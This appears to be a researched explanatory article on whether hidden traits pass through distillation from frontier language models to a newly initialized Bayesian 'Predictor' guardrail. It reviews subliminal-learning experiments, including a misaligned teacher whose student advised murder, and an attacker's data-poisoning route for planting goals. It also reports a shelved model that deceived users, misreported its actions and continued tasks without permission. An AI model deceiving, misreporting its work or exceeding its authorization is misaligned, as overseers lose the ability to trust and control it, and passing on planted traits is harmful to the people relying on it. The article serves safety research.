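# Whether hidden traits pass from frontier language models to a new Bayesian model trained on their outputs

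## The proposal to train a new Bayesian model on frontier models' outputs

Scientist AI is a design for an artificial intelligence that estimates how probable statements are and pursues no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, conceived it, and the research organisation LawZero is building it. The work is at an early stage. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes a programme that tests each component at increasing scales. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars for more researchers and computing infrastructure.

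Training such a system from scratch is slow and expensive. Frontier models, the most capable language models built by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, already contain much of the knowledge it would need, so a developer has good reason to use them in the process. But these models also have tendencies that nobody wants in a system meant to judge other AIs. Researchers disagree about whether a new network trained on a frontier model's outputs acquires these tendencies.

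### What the Predictor is for

In the Scientist AI design, the Predictor assigns probabilities only to statements that are true or false of the world. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" as an example of such a statement, and excludes strings like "Hello!" and "Red is the best color". A query is a pair (x, y), and the Predictor returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given the context x.

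The target of that estimate is a Bayesian posterior, which is what remains of an initial spread of belief after the evidence has reweighted it. The designers start from a prior P₀ over possible causal explanations of the world (one that favours short explanations, for instance) and condition it on a fixed dataset Dₙ:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

A given prior and dataset determine one right answer to each query, and more computing power should bring Q closer to it. That answer can still be wrong about the world if there is too little data or the prior is bad. In this literature, "honest" means only that preferences about outcomes don't influence the estimate.

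One intended use of the Predictor is as a guardrail. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, imagine an AI agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor would estimate the chances that the patch repairs the flaw, that it interrupts an essential service and that it opens a new weakness. Separate code would compare each estimate with a fixed safety threshold before letting the agent proceed.

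A guardrail of this kind is of little use if it has a stake in the outcome, and the designers think that current training methods tend to give it one. Language models first learn to continue human writing, and people write to persuade, bargain and get their way. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a prompt can therefore make a model imitate almost any kind of person, including one who would deceive others to protect himself, and that developers cannot foresee every prompt that would do this. Companies then usually train the model further with human feedback, which rewards answers for their effect on the person rating them. The designers also draw on an older argument that self-preservation and power are useful for achieving nearly any goal. They conclude that it is better to build a system with no goals than to try to give it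 good ones.

Fornasiere and colleagues describe three ingredients of agency: the actions open to a system, which they want to restrict; its preference for some outcomes over others, which they want to remove; and its intelligence, which they want to keep. They also separate a generator, which proposes hypotheses and arguments, from an estimator (called the Predictor in the more formal paper), which scores them. They say only the estimator has to be neutral, because it can reject a misleading argument whatever produced it. If they are right, an inherited trait would do far more damage in the estimator than in the generator.

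In the formal safety argument of Bengio and colleagues, a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries. They argue that such patterns are rare among randomly initialized networks and that nothing in the training pushes directly towards them. A teacher that tends to play down certain harms might push the Predictor towards such a pattern, but whether its outputs could still do so after the processing that the design requires is disputed.

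### Four ways to build one

The quickest way to get a working Predictor is to reuse a frontier model's weights, the billions of numbers set by its training, and fine-tune the model, which means training it somewhat further on the new objective. Bengio and colleagues proposed roughly this in 2025 for the short term, so that some guardrail would be ready early. For the long term, they proposed training from scratch to avoid both the risks of reinforcement learning and the habit of imitating people. Reusing the weights saves nearly all of the original training cost, but the new model starts with every disposition of the old one, and the developer has to hope that fine-tuning removes the bad ones.

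At the other extreme, a developer could use no frontier model. The network would start from random numbers and learn from human writing, measurements, proofs and the outputs of computer programs. The long-term plan of 2025 includes synthetic examples, but they come from the system's own world model. This route saves nothing, but the developer could say that no frontier model influenced the Predictor, which is easier to state than any claim about the effects of such influence.

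A middle option between these has two versions, both of which start with a new network. The first is distillation, which trains the new network (the student) to imitate the outputs of a frontier model (the teacher). This saves much of the work of learning from raw human text, which is repetitive, full of errors, and scarce on many subjects. The teacher can generate as many worked answers as the developer will pay for, on whatever subject the student is weak in.

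In the other version, the new network learns from human data, and a language model only sorts and labels them. The Scientist AI design needs this sorting because it requires contextualization, which means marking each record as either an established fact or a claim that somebody made. In Lu and Bengio's example, a company's statement that its product is safe should enter the data as evidence that the company said so. Bengio and colleagues describe this process as automated, but they give requirements for it rather than a finished algorithm. Using a language model as the sorter is therefore a natural guess about how somebody might do it, not LawZero's announced plan.

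Having a frontier model label human text saves human labour. If a person needed one minute per document, labelling a billion documents would take about 17 million hours, or more than 8,000 working years. Training the student takes as much computation as before, since it must still learn from the human text. The frontier model's influence is also narrower, because it chooses at most one bit per record when it assigns a two-way label, rather than every word of a paragraph.

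LawZero has decided not to initialize the Predictor from a pretrained language model. That decision concerns the Predictor's starting weights, and a network with random starting weights can still learn from text that a frontier model wrote or labelled.

### What a student receives from a teacher

Language models assign probabilities to the next piece of text. Given the words "Take the tablet with", a teacher model might assign 70 per cent to "water", 20 per cent to "food" and 10 per cent to "milk". A developer can pass this prediction on to a student model in two forms.

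Soft-label distillation hands over all three figures. Writing q for the student's own probabilities, training then reduces the quantity

L = −0.7 ln q(water) − 0.2 ln q(food) − 0.1 ln q(milk)

which is smallest when the student also gives 70, 20 and 10 per cent. Hard-label distillation hands over a single word that the developer has sampled from the teacher. In one draw out of ten that word is "milk". The student then reduces −ln q(milk), so this one step of training raises the probability of the teacher's least likely word and lowers the other two.

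Over very many draws the two methods agree, because the average of the hard-label steps equals the soft-label step, but this requires a lot of text. To estimate the 10 per cent for "milk" with a standard error of one percentage point, the student would need about 900 draws from exactly this context, and real text seldom repeats a long context even twice. In practice, a student trained on hard labels has to estimate the proportions from similar contexts. A soft label gives the proportions directly, along with the teacher's ranking of thousands of words that it would almost never produce. Soft labels are therefore more efficient for teaching, and each example also contains more information about the teacher.

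To use soft labels, the developer needs the company that runs the teacher to disclose the teacher's probabilities, whereas hard labels require only its text. The two models also need compatible tokenizers. A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens, the units to which a model assigns probabilities. If the teacher's tokenizer keeps "tablet" whole and the student's splits it into "tab" and "let", the two models' probabilities are for different tokens, and someone has to build a way to translate between them. Hard labels avoid this problem because the student's tokenizer can split the teacher's text itself.

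How alike a teacher and a student are also depends on their architecture, which is the arrangement of a network's layers and connections, and their initialization, which is the set of parameter values from which training starts. Two networks can have the same architecture and tokenizer but start from different random draws, so their initial parameter values are unrelated. By contrast, two copies of one base model (the pretrained model from which developers fine-tune a teacher or student) begin with identical parameters. The phrase "a new network" is therefore ambiguous, since a Predictor might differ from its teacher in architecture, tokenizer and initialization, or, if its builders used a standard design, in initialization alone.

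The teacher and the student also estimate different things. In the tablet example, the teacher's 70 per cent is a forecast of how often "water" comes next in text of this sort. It does not directly measure whether water is the right thing to take with the medicine. Under the 2025 plan, the Predictor is supposed to estimate the probability of events, not of the sentences that describe them. So a developer could not simply copy next-word probabilities across. One option would be to ask the teacher for a judgement, such as the chance that milk weakens a particular drug, and train the student towards that number. Another would be to store the teacher's text as a record of what a certain model wrote, and leave the student to work out how far to believe it.

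Nobody appears to have published an experiment on either option. The measurements of how traits pass from teacher to student come from language models that learned from other language models, so any claim about a Bayesian student is an inference from those measurements.

### Visible inheritance and hidden transfer

A trait here is a stable tendency in a model's behaviour, such as a preference, a habit of flattery or a readiness to deceive. It can pass to a student model in two different ways.

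Visible inheritance happens when the teacher's text or labels express the trait. Fornasiere and colleagues illustrate the general mechanism with an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". In their example, a model trained on this text in the ordinary way would reproduce the claim, and each repetition of the sentence would make the error harder to repair. Training on a teacher's outputs that contain the same claim has the same result. Somebody who read a sample of the training data would notice a trait this blatant, but slanted emphasis or a habit of leaving out inconvenient facts would take more care to spot.

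In hidden transfer, the training data are unrelated to the trait that passes from teacher to student. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a typical case. The experimenter instructs a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, then has it continue a sequence of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. The data never mention cats, but a student trained only on these numbers sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal. Experimenters have found the effect in models of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 class and in two smaller open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. It does not occur in every case, and the title of the 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

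Lists of numbers would be unusual training data for a Predictor, so it matters whether the effect also appears in ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase existing text while keeping the meaning. Students trained on the paraphrases became more likely to prefer that animal, by up to 19 percentage points, though this is the largest increase reported and not a typical one. The preference passed even when the text expressed dislike of the animal, and reading the paraphrases for their content would not have revealed it. This setting is much closer than number lists to what a developer would do with a frontier teacher.

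Frontier models have tendencies that, unlike a fondness for cats, could harm a guardrail. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, shows which of these are a current concern. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* relays a Wall Street Journal report in which OpenAI's safety chief said that the model fell short of the company's standards in tests of whether it follows human intent. According to the Journal, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and continued tasks without asking the user's permission. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), an article on the later GPT-6.2 Astra, gives OpenAI's explanation that the shelved model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization".

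### Four views

There are four views on whether tendencies like these would survive the middle path. The most reassuring is that a fresh initialization stops hidden transfer. In an experiment by Cloud and colleagues, a teacher model's liking for owls passed to a student through lists of numbers, but the effect largely depended on the two having the same base model. A second view is that hidden traits also cross between unlike models, so a new network gives less protection than its builders might expect. A third is that the Bayesian training would protect the student, because it would treat a teacher's statements as evidence about the teacher (contextualization) and would never reward the student for the effects of its answers in the world (consequence invariance). The most cautious view is that developers should keep frontier models out of the training, which goes a step beyond LawZero's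 decision against pretrained weights.

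## The view that a fresh initialization stops hidden transfer

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), which first reported hidden transfer, also gives the best reason to think that a new network would escape it. Besides the owl experiment, the paper reports tests on pairs of different models and proves a theorem that explains the effect and assumes that both models share a starting point. The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic in July 2025, and *Nature* published it in April 2026.

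### The owl experiment

Cloud and colleagues made a teacher from a model in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family by adding an instruction to love owls, which did not change its parameters. The teacher produced lists of numbers, such as 285, 574, 384, and a filter removed any answer that broke a strict format, so that only numbers remained. They then fine-tuned the original model, without the instruction, on these lists and asked the resulting student about its favourite animal in many different wordings.

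According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release on the *Nature* version, the student named its teacher's favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time. A matched control student, whose teacher had no favourite, named the same animal 12 per cent of the time. The control had the same fine-tuning on the same kind of number lists, so its 12 per cent already includes any effect the lists alone have on how often a model names that animal. Cloud and colleagues also compared the student with the original model before fine-tuning, and they got similar results with other animals and with trees.

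Other groups have since repeated the experiment on open models. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, gave a Qwen2.5-7B teacher a preference for cats and collected 2,000 answers from each model they compared. The original model chose the cat in 3.1 per cent of answers, a control student in 2.9 per cent, and that teacher's student in 91.1 per cent. The size of the effect depends heavily on the trait, though. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, tested 16 animals on Qwen, with 10,000 number lists per student, and found that preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not pass to the student.

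Cloud and colleagues checked whether the lists contained a readable reference to owls that the filter had missed. They asked language models to classify the data by trait, and they put examples into a model's prompt, instead of training on them, to see whether the model would pick up the preference by reading. Neither method reliably found the trait, and the researchers saw no sign of it when they read many examples themselves. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), discussing their results, points out that shuffling the numbers within each answer was enough to destroy the effect. If the reference lay in particular numbers, the way "666" has its associations wherever it stands in a list, it should have survived at least some of that shuffling.

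### Code, reasoning traces and a misaligned teacher

Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment with computer code and with the reasoning a model writes while solving a mathematics problem. They removed explicit references to the trait, but it still passed in both cases.

They also replaced the harmless preference with misalignment, here a general readiness to give harmful answers. They made the teacher misaligned by fine-tuning it on insecure code. The teacher then wrote number lists, and the filter removed numbers with bad associations as well as badly formatted answers. The student trained on the remaining lists still became misaligned. Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* takes its title from the student's advice to a woman who was fed up with her husband. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the student proposed eliminating humanity to end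 suffering.

The experiment with reasoning traces is the closest of these to what a Predictor's builders might do. The misaligned teacher solved mathematics problems, and the filter kept only traces that reached the correct answer and showed no misalignment. A developer who wanted worked solutions from a frontier model would probably apply similar checks. Students trained on the misaligned teacher's traces gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, but students trained on aligned teachers' traces did not, so training on mathematical reasoning was not itself the cause.

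The effect seems to weaken but not disappear when the subject matter is more ordinary. Li and colleagues kept the fine-tuning procedure fixed and changed only the prompts given to their cat-loving teacher model. A student trained on its answers to requests for random numbers chose the cat 90.8 per cent of the time. The figure was 63.1 per cent for random gibberish and 34.3 per cent for medical questions, which is still about ten times the 3.2 per cent for an unbiased baseline.

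Nature Asia reports the researchers' caution that favourite animals and trees are simple traits, and that it is not yet known how more complex ones would pass. Some later work has begun to test this. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student model became better at counting letters because its teacher was good at it, even though the student's training data had nothing to do with that task. The student's accuracy rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent.

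All of these students began as copies of the teacher's base model or of the model that became the teacher. According to this view, the traits passed because of that shared starting point.

### Tests between different models

Cloud and colleagues tested this by training student models on number lists written by teacher models. Lists from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano raised the preference in a GPT-4.1 nano student, but not in a student based on Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. Transfer also generally failed between different OpenAI models, except GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which each acquired preferences from the other's lists.

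The exception supports the view, because GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o probably have a common origin. Cloud and colleagues think it likely that OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint, a saved set of parameters from partway through training. According to TubeGraph's automatic summary of an interview with an OpenAI researcher who worked on GPT-4.1, OpenAI updated existing pretraining for the standard-sized model but pretrained the mini and nano versions anew. The researcher did not name GPT-4o as the older model, so the common checkpoint remains an inference. It would explain why traits passed both ways between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which had different later training, but did not reliably pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 nano, even though those two belong to the same generation and share a name.

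A common ancestor also seems to have been enough for hidden transfer between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Their parameters were no longer identical when the experiment began, since each model had been through months of further development.

It is less clear how much the failures show. The researchers ran each pair of models at least five times, with a different animal each time, and tested whether the average increase differed from zero. Using several animals reduces the risk of a misleading result from one, since some animals fail to pass even between copies of one model. But the test would not reliably detect an increase of two or three percentage points, and later experiments have found effects of about that size. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama student trained on a Qwen teacher's numbers named the cat in a few per cent of answers, compared with 57 to 80 per cent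 for a Qwen student. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) also reports transfer between small models with different initializations and architectures. The original claim has softened accordingly, from "only occurs" with a shared base model (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) to "mainly" in the *Nature* press release.

These tests also can't isolate the effect of initialization. GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5 started from different random numbers, but they also differ in architecture, tokenizer and pretraining data, any of which might have blocked the transfer. Cloud and colleagues base their case for initialization in particular on the theorem and an experiment on a much smaller network.

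### Why a shared start matters

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training program repeatedly calculates which way each parameter should move to reduce the error on some examples, then moves them all slightly that way. The theorem concerns a single such step. It holds that if a student starts with the same parameters its teacher started with, a sufficiently small step of imitation cannot move the student against the change that training made in the teacher, whatever inputs the two are given.

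The proof is short for the case of squared error. Write f(x; θ) for a network's output on input x when its parameters are θ. Teacher and student both start at θ₀, and the teacher's training then adds a small change Δ, which includes the trait. The teacher's output on x shifts by approximately JΔ, where the matrix J records how strongly each output responds to each parameter at θ₀. The student has not moved yet, so JΔ is also the whole gap between the two models' outputs. If the student now takes one step of size η to reduce half the squared gap, its parameters change by

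s = η Jᵀ J Δ

The dot product of s with Δ, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results, shows whether the student has gone the teacher's way. It is positive if the two changes point partly in the same direction and negative if they point partly in opposite ones. Here it is

Δ · s = η (JΔ) · (JΔ) = η |JΔ|²

and a squared length cannot be negative. With many inputs, the student's step is an average of steps like this one, and the dot product is an average of numbers that are all zero or more. If the teacher acquired its trait by gradient descent on some task, then moving along Δ also tends to reduce the student's error on that task, although the student has never seen it.

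The proof does not require x to be related to the trait. Lists of numbers are enough, as long as the teacher's training has changed what it outputs for them. Cloud and colleagues summarize the result as showing that the step necessarily moves the student toward the teacher. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) adds that the step may instead be at right angles to the teacher's change. This happens when JΔ is zero, meaning that the teacher's training did not change the outputs on which the student learns.

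The argument fails for a student with a different initialization because the gap between the outputs no longer equals JΔ. The gap now includes every difference between two unrelated networks, and the teacher's trait accounts for only a small part of it. If g is this larger gap and K is the student's own matrix of responses, the dot product becomes η (KΔ) · g, which can have either sign because KΔ and g are no longer related.

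The owl experiment doesn't meet two of the theorem's assumptions. Real fine-tuning takes thousands of steps, and after the first one the student is no longer at θ₀. The owl-loving teacher also got its trait from an instruction, so its parameters never changed and strictly speaking there was no Δ. However, Cloud and colleagues also got the effect from teachers that were fine-tuned to have a preference, and the theorem applies more directly to those. Blank and colleagues found that the instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activity, so it is reasonable to treat the instruction as a small change to the model itself.

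### A network with two parameters

The theorem and its limits are easier to see in a model with two parameters, p₁ and p₂. Given an input (x₁, x₂), the model outputs p₁x₁ + p₂x₂. Suppose training has moved a teacher's parameters from (0, 0) to (0, 1), so the second parameter holds the trait. The student's training data contain one input, (1, 1), for which the teacher outputs 0 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 1.

A student that starts at (0, 0) outputs 0, which is too low by 1. Gradient descent on half the squared error, with a step size of 0.1, adds 0.1 × 1 × (1, 1) and moves the student to (0.1, 0.1). Its trait coordinate rises by 0.1, in the teacher's direction. The teacher's first coordinate never moved, but the student's rises too, because an input of (1, 1) gives no information about which parameter was responsible for the teacher's answer.

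If the student instead starts at (3, 0), it again has none of the trait, but it outputs 3, which is too high by 2. The same rule subtracts 0.1 × 2 × (1, 1) and moves the student to (2.8, −0.2). Its output is now closer to the teacher's, but its trait coordinate has moved 0.2 further away.

With more training on the same input, each student continues in a straight line until its output is 1. Its path after that depends on whether the data contain a second input in another direction, such as (1, −1), for which the teacher's output is −1.

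| Student's start | After one step on (1, 1) | After full training on (1, 1) | After full training on (1, 1) and (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), same as teacher | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) |
| (3, 0), different | (2.8, −0.2) | (2, −1) | (0, 1) |

With one input, the student that shares the teacher's initialization ends with half the trait, and the other student ends with its opposite. With two inputs, both students become exact copies of the teacher, because only one pair of parameters gives the right output for both inputs and gradient descent reaches it from any starting point.

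Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, proved a general version of this for linear classifiers that learn from soft labels. A student whose parameters all start at zero exactly recovers its teacher's parameters when it has at least as many independent examples as parameters. With fewer examples, it recovers only the part of the teacher's parameter vector that lies in the directions its data cover. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) extends the result to a student with any starting point, which ends up matching the teacher along the directions the data cover and keeps its starting values along all others.

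A shared start is sufficient for hidden transfer under the theorem's conditions, but it is not necessary. Neither (1, 1) nor (1, −1) isolates the trait coordinate, but together they determine it regardless of the student's starting point.

A defender of the view can fairly reply that language models are far from this case. They have billions of parameters, and ten thousand lists of numbers cover very few of the possible directions. They are also nonlinear, and parameters in the same position in two networks with unrelated starting points generally have quite different functions, so there is no shared trait coordinate for the data to fix. This reply is good for a short fine-tuning run on narrow data, but weaker for a network that learns most of what it knows from a large and varied body of text produced by one teacher.

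### The handwritten-digit experiment

Cloud and colleagues also tested the theorem on small networks that recognize handwritten digits, whose starting parameters they could fully control. They adapted an earlier experiment by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, in which a student network learned to recognize the digit 3 from a teacher's outputs on images of other digits. Cloud and colleagues trained their student without any images of digits.

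Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, describe the set-up in full and repeat it 100 times. The network takes an image of 28 by 28 pixels, passes it through two hidden layers of 256 units each, and produces 13 outputs, ten for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra ones with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify real digits using only the ten digit outputs, so its extra outputs change only because the layers beneath them do. A student with the same starting parameters then learns to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

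In Kitkana and Arora's tests, this student classified 55.28 per cent of real digits correctly on average, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26 to 76 per cent. The student's training included no digits, labels or any of the teacher's digit outputs.

Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a network with one hidden layer and varied the starting parameters.

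| Student | Digits classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Same start as the teacher | 75.16% |
| Different start | 9.52% |
| No training on the teacher's outputs | 8.37% |

All three cases had the same architecture and data, so the difference in starting parameters must have caused the collapse. This result is the strongest single one in favour of the view, and it isolates the effect of the starting parameters, which the tests between language models could not do.

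Kitkana and Arora also tested whether the theorem's explanation holds over a long training run. At each step they compared the direction that would improve imitation with the direction that would improve digit recognition. The average cosine between the two was only 0.0075, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is none, but it was positive in about 78 per cent of steps. When the researchers removed the shared part from every step where it was positive, the student imitated its teacher just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10.14 per cent. Weak but usually positive agreement was therefore enough to transfer the ability, at least in this network.

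The student with the different start may have learned something useful about digits even though it failed the test. Nobody trains the student's ten digit outputs. If the student shares the teacher's start, the weights that turn its hidden layers into digit answers begin as the teacher's did, so they can still work with hidden layers that have changed in the way the teacher's did. If it has a different start, these weights are random numbers that were never fitted to anything, so what its hidden layers have learned might not show up in its answers. A fairer test would fit new output weights to real digits for this student and compare its accuracy with that of a fresh network that had never learned from the teacher. This matters for a Predictor because its answers would get plenty of training.

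### Consequences for a newly initialized Predictor

On this view, a Predictor with random starting weights could learn from a frontier model's text or labels without much risk of picking up traits that the data do not express. The theorem would give no reason to expect the Predictor's parameters to move toward the teacher's. Imitation would change them in directions unrelated to the teacher's readiness to deceive, some slightly strengthening that trait and some slightly weakening it. The builders would still have to guard against inherited traits, but they could concentrate on those that a careful reader can find in the data.

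If this view is right, LawZero's decision not to use pretrained weights would prevent most hidden transfer, provided that the builders apply it strictly. The results for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o suggest that a common origin can still matter after much separate training. A small open model from the teacher's family would therefore be a poor starting point, even if it were renamed and repurposed. Copying a single component, such as the teacher's table of token vectors, might also bring back part of the effect, though none of these experiments tested that.

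A fresh initialization also gives some protection against sabotage. Oskar Hollinsworth of the research organization FAR.AI, who reviewed the study for *Nature*, described to Live Science how an attacker could give a model a malicious goal, have it write useful training data, and publish the data. The goal could then pass to any copy of the same base model that someone fine-tuned on the data. An attacker targeting a Predictor with private random weights would have no copy of those weights from which to build a teacher.

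The protection would not extend to transfer between versions of the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues' long-term plan includes synthetic examples from the system's own world model. If one version wrote examples for the next, and both came from the same saved parameters, they would be in the situation where hidden transfer is strongest. Cloud and colleagues warn of a similar problem in ordinary language models, where a fault at one stage of development could spread to later versions through generated data. Drawing new random parameters for every version would avoid this, but each one would have to be trained from the beginning.

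The main weakness in this argument is that none of these experiments trained a language model from random weights on a teacher's output. The cross-model test briefly fine-tuned an already trained Qwen model on lists of numbers. The digit student did start from random weights, but it was trained only on noise and three meaningless outputs. A distilled Predictor might be trained on billions of words from its teacher, on every subject, while its basic concepts were still forming. In the linear case, training on data that broad removes all influence of the student's starting point.

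Even *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, which argues that transfer requires a shared initialization, limits that claim to cases where training on similar data does not itself produce the internal structures that link a trait to its traces in the output. Frontier models and a Predictor would both learn largely from the same human writing. If that writing leads different networks to form similar structures, random starting weights would protect the Predictor less and less as its training went on.

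## The view that hidden traits cross between unlike models

The models in Cloud and colleagues' failed tests differed in so many ways that nobody could tell which difference had blocked the transfer. Tang and colleagues instead tested many pairs of small open models from families whose members differ in known ways. They found hidden transfer in every kind of pair they tried, including pairs with unrelated starting weights and pairs with different architectures. The effect was usually far weaker than between copies of one model when students trained on number lists, but it was often just as strong when they trained on the teacher's full probabilities.

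### Models that differ in known ways

Most of the experiments used Pythia-160M, an open language model with 160 million parameters that was trained to continue text but not further trained as a chat assistant. The PolyPythia collection contains other versions of the same model. Some have the same initial weights but were trained on the text in a different order, and others differ in both initial weights and order. The researchers also used versions of OLMo, an open model with about a billion parameters, that were trained on different collections of text.

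PolyPythia also includes models that are supposed to have new initial weights but the original text order, which would isolate the effect of initialization. Tang and colleagues inspected the saved files and found that these models' weights differ from the original's at step 0 but match them exactly at step 1, as if the weights had been reset. The researchers therefore trained two new models with different initial weights.

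In these comparisons, initialization means the random numbers from which a model's pretraining starts. Cloud and colleagues' theorem is stricter, requiring the teacher and student to have the same parameters when the teacher's fine-tuning begins. Two Pythia models that start from the same random numbers but are trained on their text in a different order have different parameters by then. The theorem covers only the pairs in these experiments that were built from one finished model.

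### The number-list experiment

The researchers gave a teacher a preference by fine-tuning it on 50 sentence openings such as "My favorite animal is the", each completed with the same animal. The teacher then continued lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter kept only well-formed lists of up to ten whole numbers below 1,000, and the student trained on 10,000 of these.

Cloud and colleagues had asked their students to name a favourite animal and counted the replies. Tang and colleagues measured the probability that the student gave to the animal's name as the next word, averaged over 50 new sentences such as "The animal I admire most is the". This measure can detect a shift too small to change many replies. The untrained students with 160 million parameters gave the animals probabilities from about 0.1 to 1.2 per cent.

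Each matched control trained on number lists from the teacher's base model, which had no added preference. The researchers usually made ten teachers for each pair of models and tried 30 to 56 combinations of student training settings, with one control for each. A single pair could therefore yield 560 students and 56 controls for one animal.

A student counted as an exceedance if it gave the animal a higher probability than every control for the same pair did. This standard is demanding because the student also has to beat controls with more favourable settings than its own.

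### Finding a thin effect

When the teacher and student were unlike models, most students failed this standard, so an average over all of them would largely hide the few that passed. Looking only at the best students would also be unreliable, because some of several thousand runs will score high by luck. Tang and colleagues therefore used a permutation test to estimate how many exceedances luck alone would produce.

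Each pair of models has ten students and one control for each combination of settings. If the teachers' preference made no difference, any of the eleven runs could equally well have been the control. The test therefore labels one of the eleven at random as the control in every combination, finds the new highest control for each pair, and counts the exceedances again. Repeating this 20,000 times gives the range of counts to expect if nothing had passed from teacher to student.

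For Pythia models that differed in both initial weights and text order, the researchers trained 26,879 students and found 5,010 exceedances. In 95 per cent of the shuffles the count was no higher than 586, and none reached 5,010. By a rough calculation, a student no different from its 56 controls would exceed all of them about one time in 57, or just under 2 per cent of the time. The observed share was 19 per cent.

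This test can establish that transfer happens under some of the settings tried. It doesn't imply that a typical run transfers anything.

### Results for number lists

The gains below are in percentage points over the matched control, and the median covers only the runs that beat every control.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain among those | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
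| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same initial weights, different text order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different initial weights, same text order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Different initial weights and text order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, both directions | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, both directions | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

When both initial weights and text order differed, four runs in five did not beat the controls, and half of those that did gained less than a percentage point. A gain of that size can still double the probability of an animal that started below 1 per cent. Gains also varied widely between animals. For dogs, the median gain among successful runs was 5.6 points and the largest was 61.1, while for pigs the median was 0.4. One combination did not pass the test. Between models with different initial weights and the same text order, a preference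 for lions gave 98 exceedances, about the upper end of what chance would produce.

In the two cross-model cases with enough transfer to check, the probability of "dog" rose by three to four percentage points, and none of the nine other animals gained more than a tenth of a point, so the students had not simply become more likely to mention animals.

In the Pythia models, the dog preference rose about seven points more, on average, in students that shared the teacher's initial weights but not its text order than in students that shared neither. Sharing only the text order gave no such advantage. In the OLMo models, sharing initial weights made no detectable difference among students that had learned from a different collection of text than their teachers.

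One comparison suggests that strong transfer through number lists requires more than shared initial weights. The researchers retrained Pythia-160M with its original initial weights, text order and training software version, but on different hardware, which can cause small rounding differences to build up during training. Transfer between the retrained model and the original was only about as strong as between models that had read their text in different orders. The large effects therefore seem to depend on the student being a copy of the trained network the teacher came from. This is good news for the builders of a Predictor, which would never be such a copy.

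### Why earlier tests found nothing

These results are compatible with Cloud and colleagues' failure to find transfer between different models. Their tests could easily miss a gain of two or three points, and most successful runs between Pythia models that shared neither initial weights nor text order gained less than that. A visible effect would have required an unusually favourable pair of models, animal and choice of settings.

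Other work also finds weak transfer between different models, as *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* did with the Llama student and Qwen teacher. *Seed-Induced Uniqueness in Transformer Models* (2025) tested models with the same architecture and training data but different random starts. Transfer between them fell substantially, even though a standard measure of similarity in their internal activity stayed above 0.9 out of 1. The paper attributes the drop to the small part of the activity that carries the trait, which did not line up between the models although the rest did.

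For hard labels, then, the evidence contradicts the claim that hidden transfer requires a shared starting point, but it suggests that a different starting point usually removes most of the effect. A developer who trained a Predictor on text from an unrelated frontier model could expect much less hidden transfer than in the owl experiment but could not rule it out.

Builders could not ignore a remaining effect just because it is small in percentage points, since whether it matters depends on the use. If a guardrail blocks any action with more than a 1 per cent chance of serious harm, and the right estimate for some action is 1.2 per cent, a downward bias of 0.8 points would reduce the estimate to 0.4 per cent and the guardrail would let the action through. This example is only an illustration. Nobody has measured a bias of this kind in a harm estimate, which is a very different quantity from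 the probability of an animal's name at the end of a sentence.

### Training on the teacher's probabilities

Tang and colleagues' soft-label experiments used on-policy distillation. The student reads the first 64 tokens of a real document and writes up to 128 more, so it never reads anything the teacher wrote. At each position in the continuation, the teacher gives its probabilities for every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them.

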